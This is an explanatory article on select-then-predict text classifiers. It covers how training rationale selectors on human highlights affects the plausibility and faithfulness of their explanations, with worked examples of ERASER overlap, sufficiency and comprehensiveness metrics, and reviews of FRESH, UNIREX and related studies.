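# Plausibility and faithfulness when rationale selectors are trained on human highlights

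## How select-then-predict models work and how human highlights train them

A select-then-predict model is a text classifier with two parts, a selector and a predictor. The selector reads the whole text and decides which words to pass on. The predictor receives only those words and assigns a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Researchers in natural language processing developed this design because an ordinary neural classifier gives a label without reasons. In a select-then-predict model, the selected words (the selection, or "rationale" in much of the literature) also serve as an explanation, because the predictor receives nothing else.

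*UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) calls an explanation of this kind plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. To make selections more plausible, researchers have trained selectors to copy highlights, the spans that human annotators marked as evidence for a label. Researchers disagree about whether selections stay faithful after such training. Most of the experiments directly relevant to this question date from 2019 to 2023 and used models about the size of BERT, a 2018 language model far smaller than current systems.

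### The two parts and the mask

Take a nine-word review: "The plot is thin but the acting is superb." Its gold label, the label in the dataset, is "positive". The selector assigns a one or a zero to every word, and this list of ones and zeros is the mask. If the selector keeps the last three words, the mask is 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1. The model then computes

prediction = predictor(mask ⊙ text)

where ⊙ means multiplication position by position. Each word enters the model as a vector of numbers. Multiplying by one leaves the vector alone and multiplying by zero wipes it out, so the predictor receives "acting is superb" and six blanks. The selector computed the mask from the full text, including the words that it then removed.

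Implementations differ in what they substitute for the dropped words. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) uses BERT for both the selector and the predictor, and replaces each dropped word with the placeholder vector that BERT's original training used for hidden words. Each placeholder stays in the dropped word's position, so the predictor also receives the positions of the selected words.

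The names of the parts vary too. In the 2016 paper that introduced the neural version of the design, the selector is the "generator" and the predictor is the "encoder", but in the main benchmark paper, published three years later, "encoder" means the selector.

### Training a selector without highlights

That 2016 paper is Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola's *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. Its selector is unsupervised: it learns from task labels alone, and highlights play no part in training. Two demands take their place. The selected words must suffice for the right prediction, and they must be few and close together. For one text and one mask, the cost is

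cost = ‖predictor(mask ⊙ text) − y‖² + λ₁ · Σ maskₜ + λ₂ · Σ |maskₜ − maskₜ₋₁|

The first term is the task loss, which measures the distance between the prediction and the gold label y. Lei and colleagues used squared error because they predicted ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, but classifiers normally use cross-entropy. The second term counts the selected words. The third counts the switches between selected and unselected words, so it penalizes scattered selections.

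In the film review, "acting is superb" and "plot … acting … superb" both select three words, but the first has one switch and the second has five. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ in their main experiment, so the penalties total 5λ₁ for the first selection and 13λ₁ for the second. The scattered selection therefore has a lower total loss only if its task loss is lower by more than 8λ₁.

Training runs into a technical problem, because a mask of ones and zeros cannot change by a small amount and ordinary gradient descent needs small changes. Lei and colleagues made the selector probabilistic. It gives each possible mask a probability, and training samples a few masks, computes the cost of each and adjusts the selector by the average of

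cost × gradient of log p(mask | text)

This makes cheap masks more likely and expensive ones less likely. The method belongs to the REINFORCE family of algorithms from reinforcement learning.

Lei and colleagues tested the model on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. Annotators had labelled each sentence in about a thousand reviews with the aspect it discussed, and the study used these labels only for testing. The better version of the selector picked words from the right sentences 96% of the time for appearance, 95% for smell and 80% for palate. A neural model with attention weights that picked about as many words scored 81%, 88% and 65%. A selector can therefore pick roughly the text people would highlight without being trained on human highlights, at least where each aspect has its own sentence.

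Training is fragile, though, and Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) list the recurring problems in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*. Sampling makes gradient estimates noisy. The predictor may adapt too early to the near-random selections of an untrained selector, after which neither part improves. If the penalties are too strong for the weak learning signal, the selector collapses and picks every word or none.

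Later work mostly kept the select-then-predict design and changed how it was implemented. Many models now replace REINFORCE with the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the selector's scores and produces an almost binary mask that gradients can flow through. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) selects whole sentences and lets the designer directly set how sparse the mask should be. The design also remains in use for very long documents. *MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) trains a model from document labels alone to pick a handful of short excerpts and classify from those, on collections of tweets that run to nearly a million tokens (words and word fragments).

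### Training a selector on highlights

A supervised selector is trained to reproduce human highlights. Suppose an annotator highlighted "the acting is superb". The human mask is then 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1, and the selector is trained to predict the 0 or 1 for each word. If several annotators highlighted the text, their masks must be merged. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) includes a word in the merged mask if at least half of the annotators who gave highlights marked it.

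Carton and colleagues write the supervised loss as

loss = task loss + (λ / L) · Σ cross-entropy(human maskᵢ, selector's maskᵢ)

where L is the number of words and λ sets how much the highlights count against the task. The new term replaces the penalty on length, since the highlights already show how much to select.

The cross-entropy loss for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the selector gave to the right answer. Suppose the selector gives "superb" a probability of 0.95 of being in the mask. The annotator highlighted the word, so the loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. The second "the" was also highlighted but gets a probability of only 0.30, so its loss is 1.20. "Thin" was not highlighted and gets 0.40, so its loss is −ln 0.60, or 0.51. Training therefore raises the probability of "the" and lowers that of "thin". The predictor is not part of this calculation. The annotator's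 highlights were fixed before the model existed, so the target stays the same whatever the predictor does with the words.

Chan and colleagues point out a related mismatch. Annotators highlight evidence for the gold label, while an explanation should explain the label that the model predicts. If the predictor calls the review negative, the highlight is still "the acting is superb". Chan and colleagues regard this as tolerable noise when the model's parts are trained together, because the predictions move towards the gold labels anyway.

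### Joint training and pipelines

The loss above has two terms, and in joint training both of them affect the selector. Suppose most reviews containing the word "but" in a training set happen to be positive. The task loss pushes the selector to keep "but" because it helps the predictor, while the highlight term pushes the selector to drop it because no annotator highlighted it. The weight λ determines which term has more influence. A jointly trained supervised selector is therefore a compromise between what people marked and what helps the predictor get the gold label. Carton and colleagues found it useful to train the predictor on full texts first, which seemed to make collapse less likely.

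A pipeline trains the selector and the predictor separately. The selector learns from the human highlights and then stays fixed, so the task loss never updates it. A predictor with its own parameters learns to classify from selected text. In the pipelines in *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), the predictor was trained on the human-highlighted passages and received the selector's choices only at test time, so its training did not prepare it for any mistakes by the selector. A pipeline can also work without human highlights. The FRESH method, for example, selects text using importance scores from another model.

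In joint training, the selector is optimized directly to help the predictor reach the gold label, whereas in a pipeline it can learn about labels only through the highlights.

### The ERASER benchmark and overlap with highlights

DeYoung and colleagues built ERASER so that researchers could compare such models on common data. It contains seven English datasets with both labels and highlights. Movie Reviews has 2,000 reviews, averaging 774 tokens, which the model classifies as positive or negative. In FEVER, the model decides whether a Wikipedia passage supports or refutes a claim, and in MultiRC, whether a proposed answer to a reading-comprehension question is true. In e-SNLI, it decides whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and the texts average 16 tokens. The other three are BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages), Evidence Inference (reports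 of clinical trials) and CoS-E (commonsense questions).

The benchmark measures plausibility by overlap with the highlights, in three ways. Token F1 works word by word. Precision is the share of selected words that annotators highlighted, recall is the share of highlighted words that the selector found, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

For the selection "acting is superb" against the highlight "the acting is superb", precision is 3/3, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.86.

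Intersection over union (IOU) compares two spans by dividing the number of words they share by the number of words in either span, which here gives 3/4. ERASER counts a selected span as a match if its IOU with a highlighted span exceeds 0.5, and computes an F1 score from the matches. Selecting only "superb" would give an IOU of 1/4, which is too low to match.

The third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), applies to selectors that give each word a score. To compute it, one lowers the cut-off step by step and plots precision against recall. Suppose the selector ranks "superb", "acting" and the second "is" at the top, then "thin", then the second "the". Precision at the four highlighted words is 1, 1, 1 and 4/5. Averaging these values, a common way to compute the area, gives 0.95. Such a score needs a baseline for comparison, and in Brinner and Zarrieß's experiments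 on movie reviews, random scores reached 0.316. A select-then-predict model trained without highlights reached 0.516, and a plain word tagger trained on highlights reached 0.670.

Training on highlights usually raises overlap a good deal. Carton and colleagues trained the same BERT-based model both ways on three of the ERASER datasets:

| Dataset | Token F1, unsupervised selector | Token F1, supervised selector | Task accuracy, unsupervised | Task accuracy, supervised |
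|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 0.222 | 0.465 | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| FEVER | 0.226 | 0.684 | 88.3% | 90.7% |
| e-SNLI | 0.406 | 0.587 | 88.9% | 87.8% |

Accuracy hardly changed, apart from a modest gain on FEVER. This is a little surprising, because the highlights contain information useful for the task. When Carton and colleagues gave an ordinary BERT classifier only the human-highlighted words of MultiRC, its accuracy rose from 68% to 74%. The supervised selector did not reproduce the highlights well enough to achieve that gain.

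DeYoung and colleagues found the same general pattern with a version of the 2016 model, except on Movie Reviews, where supervision lowered token F1 from 0.322 to 0.285 but raised the IOU-based score from 0.012 to 0.124. The supervised selector found fewer of the right words, or added more wrong ones, but came closer to the annotators' spans. Whether supervision brings a selector closer to human highlights can therefore depend on the measure. Their unsupervised selector scored zero overlap on five of the seven datasets, and its training had degenerated in at least two of those cases, so some of the large gains from supervision are partly due to the baseline's failure to train properly.

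Human highlights are an imperfect standard for evaluating selectors. Annotators often stopped once they had marked enough evidence to justify the label, so a selector can lose precision by picking good evidence that they left unmarked. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected fuller highlights for several test sets. Annotators also disagree with each other. On Movie Reviews, individual annotators averaged an F1 of about 0.80 against the majority vote.

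Recent work still uses these measures on larger models. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) added a selector to an eight-billion-parameter language model and trained it on highlights of moral language in tweets, using the same word-by-word cross-entropy. Token F1 was 0.63, against 0.12 for a variant without the highlights. Their classifier still receives the whole text and only shifts its attention towards the selected words, so the model is related to select-then-predict models but lacks their central restriction.

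### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Overlap compares the selection with people and leaves the predictor out. To measure faithfulness, ERASER changes the input and watches the probability of the label that the model predicted for the full text:

comprehensiveness = p(label | full text) − p(label | text without the selection)

sufficiency = p(label | full text) − p(label | selection alone)

Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on the full film review. Without the selected words, "acting is superb", the text reads "The plot is thin but the", and the probability falls to 0.35. With the selected words alone, it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. The model lost most of its confidence without the selected words and kept nearly all of it with only those words, as one would hope if they had driven the prediction. A good selection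 has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, although the name "sufficiency" suggests that higher is better. Either score can be negative. Sufficiency, for instance, is negative when the model is more confident on the selection alone than on the full text.

For methods that score every word, ERASER repeats the calculation with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words and averages the results. Brinner and Zarrieß average over 19 cut-offs, from 5% to 95%, and use the probability of the correct label instead of the predicted one, so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable, even on the same dataset.

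A text with most of its words missing is unlike anything in an ordinary classifier's training data, so the probability may drop because the input is strange, regardless of what the missing words said. Carton and colleagues describe this weakness for sufficiency, but it affects comprehensiveness too. Comprehensiveness can also understate a phrase's importance when the text makes a similar point elsewhere. If the review went on to say "a wonderful cast", removing "acting is superb" might barely change the probability, even though the model had used both phrases.

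For select-then-predict models, it is also unclear what the two scores mean, because the predictor never receives the full text in normal use. An experimenter has to feed it in specially to get the first term of either formula. DeYoung and colleagues did not report the scores for these models. They regarded the selections as "inherently faithful", since we know by construction which words the predictor used, and reported only overlap, for selectors with and without supervision. On that reasoning, training on highlights can improve the explanation for its readers without making it less faithful. But the selector is also part of the model, and it reads the full text, so training it to copy human highlights may change what we can learn about the model from the selection.

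## Why plausibility and faithfulness are separate properties

Plausibility depends on a selection and the people who read it, while faithfulness depends on the selection and the model behind it, so either can change while the other stays the same. For example, the selection "acting is superb", from the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", will not convince a reader who knows no English, even though the model is unchanged. English-speaking readers would find the selection just as convincing if the model were replaced by an ordinary classifier that reads the whole review and calls it positive because it contains the word "but". The selection would then no longer show what produced the label.

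In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that many papers confused the two properties, or measured one without saying which. One of their examples is a component that learns from human-written explanations to justify a classifier's output in prose, which is close to a selector trained on highlights. The component's training rewards explanations that resemble what people write, but never checks them against the classifier. A select-then-predict model has one advantage over this component because its predictor receives the selected words, though researchers disagree about how much that helps.

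### The four combinations

An explanation is both plausible and faithful if the film-review model relies on "acting is superb" and displays those words.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate a plausible but unfaithful explanation with a judge who receives a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. Suppose the explanation lists earlier convictions, but the model relied on the defendant's postcode. The judge has no reason to doubt the explanation and bases a legal decision on a false account of the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg think the combination of plausible and unfaithful may be the worst of all.

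A rationale can also be faithful but implausible. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads radiology reports and predicts cancer from the name of the hospital, because biased training data linked the two. A doctor would look for symptoms and find the hospital's name absurd as a reason for a diagnosis. A selection consisting of that name is still faithful, and it is useful because it shows the doctor that the prediction may be unreliable.

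An explanation can also be neither plausible nor faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Highlighted punctuation is unconvincing and has no connection with the prediction. People would still make better decisions with this system than without it, because they could use the highlighted punctuation to recognize wrong answers. An explanation can therefore help its users without being faithful.

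### Why people cannot score faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that evaluations of faithfulness should not involve human judgment. People cannot tell whether an explanation matches what the model did, because if they understood the model, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can produce a set of correct explanations to train or test against.

The same is true of human highlights, since annotators normally make them without any knowledge of the model. In the hospital example, the annotator would highlight the symptoms. If the model relied on the hospital's name, a faithful selection of that name would score zero on token F1, while an unfaithful selection of the symptoms would score close to 1. Token F1 would therefore rank the unfaithful explanation higher, even though the faithful one would have exposed a fault in the model.

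Jacovi and Goldberg also want gold labels kept out of the evaluation, because they bring in people's ideas of what the model ought to do, and because we need explanations for wrong predictions as much as for right ones. They apply the same standard to models described as interpretable by design. They consider that description "a claim until proven otherwise", and cite attention weights, which researchers first took to be interpretable and later doubted.

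What remains are tests on the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg sort the existing ones by the assumption behind them, without endorsing any of the three:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. A method whose explanations change sharply between near-identical inputs is then unfaithful.
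- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. An experimenter can then delete the supposedly important words and see whether the prediction changes.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rest on the last assumption, that words contribute independently of each other. This is false for some texts. In "not bad", for example, each word's effect depends on the other.

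### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

When Jacovi and Goldberg were writing, researchers mostly used such tests to show that a method was unfaithful, by finding a case where it failed. Jacovi and Goldberg considered this unproductive. An explanation is simpler than the process it describes and leaves information out, so on some inputs it will not match that process. Anyone who looks for a counterexample will probably find one, and every method ends up being judged unfaithful.

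They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking how faithful a method is on which tasks and inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or only for some kinds of input within a single task. For selectors trained on highlights, the question is then how much the training changes faithfulness and on which texts, rather than simply whether the selector is faithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), on systems that describe a model's internal states in words, explicitly adopts this graded view.

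A matter of degree needs a scale, however, and the available scales conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases in which two measures of faithfulness prefer opposite explanations of the same output. It is easy to see how this can happen with sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.80 for "The film is not bad and the cast is fine", and compare two selections:

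| Selection | Probability from selection alone | Probability without selection | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| "cast is fine" | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Deleting "not" leaves "The film is bad", so the model's confidence in its original prediction drops sharply, but "not" means little by itself. Comprehensiveness therefore favours "not", while sufficiency favours "cast is fine". Neither result is a mistake, since the two scores measure different things. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, partly because conclusions vary with the task and the model. But imperfect measures of faithfulness do not justify using plausibility instead, because it is a different property.

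### When the model gets the label wrong

Human highlights mark evidence for the gold label. If the model predicts a different label, a selector that copies the highlights perfectly will show evidence against the model's prediction.

Chan and colleagues give examples from SST, a dataset of short film-review texts with sentiment labels. One reads "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description." Annotators highlighted "bad" and "ridiculous". A select-then-predict model called A2R+P, whose selector was also trained on highlights, selected similar words but predicted "positive". Five people rated how well its selection fitted its prediction on a scale from 1 to 5, and all gave it a 1.

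This selection overlaps well with the highlights, but it is a highly implausible explanation of the model's answer because readers cannot see how the selected words led to "positive". So overlap can fail even as a measure of plausibility. The selection may still be faithful in a narrow sense, since the predictor received only those words.

These examples come from a user study that Chan and colleagues ran because they distrusted overlap for this reason. They took 50 random test sentences from SST and recruited five annotators. In one task, annotators saw a sentence with a model's selection marked and guessed whether the model had predicted "positive" or "negative". In the other, they also saw the prediction and rated how well the selection fitted it. Every selection had as many words as the human highlight for that sentence, so length could not explain the differences.

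The study compared A2R+P with three classifiers that take the whole text as input: SGT+P and two versions of UNIREX. UNIREX is Chan and colleagues' own method and trains for plausibility and faithfulness together. The token F1 scores below come from the full test set.

| Source of the marked words | Token F1 | Label guessed correctly | Confidence in guess (1–4) | Fit with prediction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
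| UNIREX (DLM-FP) | 0.73 | 83.6% | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| A2R+P | 0.71 | 41.2% | 2.83 | 2.97 |
| SGT+P | 0.51 | 80.8% | 2.34 | 3.64 |
| UNIREX (AA-FP) | 0.50 | 72.0% | 2.00 | 3.26 |
| Human highlights | – | 81.2% | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| No words marked | – | 92.0% | 3.02 | – |

In the last two rows there was no model, so a guess counted as correct if it matched the gold label.

A2R+P and the better UNIREX model overlapped with the highlights almost equally, but people correctly guessed the model's prediction about twice as often for UNIREX. For A2R+P their guesses were worse than chance, yet they were more confident than with any other model's selections. SGT+P had much lower overlap, but people guessed its predictions nearly as well as UNIREX's. Chan and colleagues conclude that automatic plausibility scores can mislead. They attribute the A2R+P result to the model often predicting the wrong label while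 its selections supported the right one.

That explanation fits badly with another figure in the same paper, where A2R+P has a test accuracy of 81.3% on SST. A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose people work out the gold label a fraction *a* of the time, the model predicts it a fraction *m* of the time, and their errors are unrelated. People then guess the model's prediction correctly with probability

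a · m + (1 − a) · (1 − m)

since they succeed when both are right or both are wrong. From the last two rows of the table, *a* lies somewhere between 0.81 and 0.92. With *m* at 0.81, people should have guessed correctly about 70 to 76% of the time. To get 41.2%, *m* would have to be between 0.36 and 0.40, which means about 30 wrong predictions in 50 sentences. At the reported accuracy one would expect nine or ten, and a random sample is very unlikely to contain 30.

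Something else probably went wrong, perhaps a badly trained copy of the model or a mix-up of labels, but this is a guess. The 41.2% is not good evidence of how supervised select-then-predict models typically behave. The annotators also agreed with each other only weakly. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25 for the guesses and 0.16 for the ratings of fit. The individual examples are better evidence than the average. They show that a selection can match the highlights and still contradict the prediction, which can happen whenever the model is wrong.

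### Whether accuracy makes overlap informative

A defender of overlap could accept all this and restrict the claim to accurate models. They could argue that a model that nearly always predicts the right label presumably uses real evidence. People highlight real evidence too, so a selection that matches their highlights probably contains the evidence the model used.

In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2023) call strong overlap with human highlights "a good indicator that sensible rationales have been selected", but allow that it may not match the network's reasoning perfectly. In their 2025 paper, on a single model that classifies the whole text and scores each word's importance, they add that film reviews are a good test of overlap because the task is easy. A mismatch with the highlights is then unlikely to come from the model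 failing to understand the text.

The argument has some force, but an accurate model may still be using a shortcut. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) demonstrated this with images in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a clue that often indicated the class, such as a coloured square in the corner. As the clue became more reliable, ordinary classifiers became more accurate on test images with the same clue and less accurate on images where its colour was random. The hospital model could likewise use a shortcut and still score well on reports from the same hospitals. High accuracy is evidence against a shortcut only if the shortcut would fail on the test data.

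Overlap and faithfulness scores can also diverge when the classifier is the same. In the mask-optimization paper, Brinner and Zarrieß compared several ways of explaining one BERT classifier of film reviews. Their own method had the highest token F1, at 0.473, and a comprehensiveness of 0.518. Shapley value sampling adds words in random order and records how the prediction changes. It had a lower token F1, at 0.428, but a higher comprehensiveness, at 0.728, and it also did better on sufficiency. Brinner and Zarrieß point out that Shapley sampling has an unfair advantage because it computes nearly the same thing as comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Still, choosing between the two methods by overlap would have meant picking the one with worse faithfulness scores.

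Overlap with human highlights can be weak evidence of faithfulness for a selector trained without them, but it is close to no evidence for one trained on them. A result supports a hypothesis only if the result would be less likely were the hypothesis false. Suppose a method that has never used highlights has a 60% chance of high overlap if its explanations are faithful and a 20% chance if they are not. Finding high overlap then triples the odds that they are faithful. A selector trained on highlights has learned to reproduce them, so it may have a 90% chance of high overlap whether or not its explanations are faithful, in which case high overlap leaves the odds unchanged.

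Dembinsky and colleagues trained image classifiers so that their explanations, which were maps of the important pixels, concentrated on the clothing. On average, this moved up to 14 percentage points more of the marked importance onto the clothing, but raised accuracy on images with random clues by at most 1.6 points. The explanations had therefore improved far more than the behaviour. Training on images with everything but the clothing removed raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average.

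In one setting, a combination of these methods made the classifier rely less on the coloured square and made its explanations look much better, but the explanations' measured faithfulness fell. Dembinsky and colleagues interpret this to mean that the explanations shifted towards the clothing more than the classifier did. Before this training, the explanations could be highly faithful because they pointed at the square. These models had no separate selector and always received the whole image, so the result does not apply directly to select-then-predict models. It does show that training can improve how an explanation looks faster than it changes what the model uses.

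*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) makes a similar argument about language models that explain human choices. Accurate predictions and plausible reasons do not together amount to an explanation, because a good predictor followed by a separate step that generates persuasive reasons could produce both. Evidence for an explanation has to rule out that simpler arrangement.

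### Overlap in recent work

Overlap with human highlights remains a standard criterion. In their 2025 paper, Brinner and Zarrieß rank methods by the sum of token F1, the IOU-based score, and comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. On film reviews, their model scores 0.466 + 0.203 + 0.851 + 0.029 = 1.549. A method can offset lower faithfulness in this sum by matching human highlights more closely, so the total is hard to interpret as a measure of either property. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* evaluates both plausibility against highlights and faithfulness, and Fu and Rizoiu's 2026 work on moral language reports token F1. *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey by Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), assesses explanation methods for language models on both plausibility and faithfulness and describes a tension between them.

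Dai and Goebel are the clearest in rejecting overlap with human highlights as an objective metric, because it penalizes a faithful model for exposing a bias in its training data. They grant that overlap may be useful "to some degree", since human knowledge partly matches the patterns in the data, but they prefer to limit how much text the model may select and then measure its accuracy. On IMDB film reviews, their BERT-based model reached 91.2% accuracy with about 10% of the words, compared with 91.4% for a classifier given the full text.

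Accuracy is also a flawed replacement. It depends on gold labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg excluded from the evaluation of faithfulness, and it shows only that the predictor can get the label from the selected words, not how it does so. A selector could infer the label itself and encode it in an arbitrary choice of words, and accuracy would still be very high. Dai and Goebel acknowledge that select-then-predict models are vulnerable to this, but they rely on the architecture for faithfulness because the predictor can use only what the selector passes on.

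## The view that the guarantee holds whatever trained the selector

Many researchers, like Dai and Goebel, rely on the architecture for faithfulness. They hold that how the selector was trained makes no difference, because the predictor still sees only the words selected. Similarly, if an assistant photocopies one page of a long file and a loan officer decides from that page alone, we know what the officer read, whatever the assistant's reasons for copying it.

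DeYoung and colleagues applied this standard equally to selectors trained with and without highlights. The view is still current. *Tree-of-Evidence* (2026), which presents a method for searching for evidence across several kinds of data, lists "faithfulness guarantees" and hard selection among the method's distinguishing features. The most developed defence of the view came with FRESH in 2020.

### How FRESH works

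Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, designed FRESH to avoid the unstable joint training of the 2016 model. They first train a support model, an ordinary BERT classifier that predicts the label from the full text. They use it only to score the importance of each word, and they tried both attention weights and gradients as scores. Attention weights show how heavily BERT draws on each word's vector when it builds its summary of the text. Gradients measure how much a small change to a word's vector would change the output.

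A simple rule then turns the scores into a mask. Suppose the support model scores the film review like this:

| The | plot | is | thin | but | the | acting | is | superb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

One way to keep three words is to take the three with the highest scores, which gives "thin … acting … superb". Another is to take the three-word span with the highest total score, which gives "acting is superb" at 0.51. For datasets with human highlights, Jain and colleagues kept about as many words as annotators had marked on average, so even the length of their unsupervised selections was based on human annotation.

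The extractor, FRESH's name for the part that makes the selection, can be either this rule or a BERT model that learns to predict the mask from the text. The predictor is a new BERT classifier that Jain and colleagues train and test only on extracted words, in this case "acting is superb" with the label "positive".

The table gives macro F1, which averages the F1 of each label, for the best variant of each model:

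| Dataset | Words kept | Classifier with full text | FRESH | 2016 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Evidence Inference (abstracts only) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Movie Reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

FRESH lost only one point on the long film reviews and on MultiRC, but nine on SST, where the average text has 17 words and the predictor gets three or four of them. Its F1 on SST also varied less across five random seeds, from 0.80 to 0.82, compared with 0.47 to 0.84 for the 2016 model.

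### Highlights as one more source of targets

Attention weights may not show what drives a classifier. BERT's vector for "superb" already mixes in information from the rest of the review, so a high weight on it may partly reflect "thin". Jain and colleagues accept this criticism, but they argue that it does no harm in FRESH because the method uses the weights only to supply training targets for the extractor, not as an explanation. If the weights are poor, the extractor passes on unhelpful words and the predictor becomes less accurate, but it still works from those words. The selections therefore "remain faithful with respect to pred", the predictor.

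The guarantee does not depend on where the training targets come from, so annotators can supply them just as unfaithful scores can. Human highlights therefore need not reflect any model's reasoning. Jain and colleagues consider the ability to mix human highlights with the support model's targets an advantage of a trainable extractor.

Jain and colleagues tried this on two datasets, with highlights for 0%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training texts. On Evidence Inference, FRESH's predictions improved slightly and the 2016 model's improved considerably, though the 2016 model's results still varied a good deal between runs. Neither model improved on MultiRC. They held that the construction already guaranteed faithfulness, and their experiment measured only how well the models predicted labels, so it does not show whether highlights changed anything else.

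Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, also built a model whose selections are faithful by construction, but they believe that selections are more trustworthy without training on highlights. An unsupervised model selects a sentence only because it is useful for the task, whereas training on highlights adds a second objective. Their model uses BERT to predict a label from each sentence of a document separately, together with the claim or question. It then selects the sentence with the most confident prediction and gives that sentence's label as its answer.

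On MultiRC, Glockner and colleagues found that when the unsupervised model correctly judged an answer to be false, it had selected a sentence from the human highlights only 36% of the time. Adding the second objective, training on highlights, raised this to 80%, but the best accuracy on the task stayed about the same. They conclude that the model could recognize false answers without the highlighted sentence because it found nothing to support them. It learned from the highlights to select a relevant sentence that the task did not require. The guarantee covers both versions of the model, although readers would often see different explanations for the same answer.

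### Whether people can use the selections

Jain and colleagues also tested plausibility by having people do the predictor's task. They showed three annotators each selection from 100 test texts in each of two datasets. The annotators chose a label and rated how easy the words were to read, from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of texts for which the majority chose the gold label, with average readability in brackets.

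| Source of the words | Movie Reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Human highlights | 99% (3.82) | 87% (4.16) |
| FRESH, one span | 92% (3.88) | 69% (3.68) |
| FRESH, scattered words | 87% (3.63) | 65% (2.50) |
| 2016 model, one span | 88% (4.17) | 57% (3.63) |
| 2016 model, scattered words | 84% (2.90) | 66% (2.19) |
| Random span | 84% (3.80) | 65% (3.49) |
| Random words | 65% (2.07) | 58% (2.39) |

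People found spans easier to read than scattered words. They labeled more texts correctly from FRESH's spans than from any other model's selections, but the comparison with random spans weakens this result. On film reviews, people chose the correct label from a random span 84% of the time, probably because 30% of a review is more than 200 words and most passages of that length reveal the verdict. On MultiRC, FRESH beat random spans by four points, which is well within sampling error for 100 texts.

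In the study, human highlights did far better on MultiRC than any model's selections, which suggests why one might want to train selectors on them. But the study did not compare selectors trained with and without highlights.

### Supervised pipelines for clinical trials

Researchers had built pipelines on human highlights before FRESH. In *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*, Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues (2019) had models read articles of about 4,200 words and answer questions such as how a drug affected pain compared with a placebo. The possible answers were that the outcome significantly increased, significantly decreased or showed no significant difference. Doctors answered more than 10,000 such questions and marked the passages that supported their answers.

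In Lehman and colleagues' pipeline, one network learns to select whole sentences that contain marked evidence, and a second classifies from those sentences. They expected the marked passages to make predictions more accurate, and saw the ability to show evidence as an additional advantage.

The neural pipeline reached an F1 of only 0.42, compared with 0.52 for the best model that read the whole article and 0.47 for a network that received the question but no article. A network given the doctors' own passages reached 0.74, so the pipeline's weak point was finding the evidence. In *Evidence Inference 2.0*, DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the pipeline with BERT-type models and passed only the highest-scoring sentence to the classifier. F1 rose to 0.78, close to the 0.85 that the same kind of classifier reached with the doctors' passages.

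Lehman and colleagues also found a reason to keep the stages separate. They trained the attention weights of a full-text model on the doctors' passages, then trained the whole model on the task. Agreement with the doctors fell sharply as soon as the second phase began. A pipeline avoids this drop because its selector stays fixed during task training.

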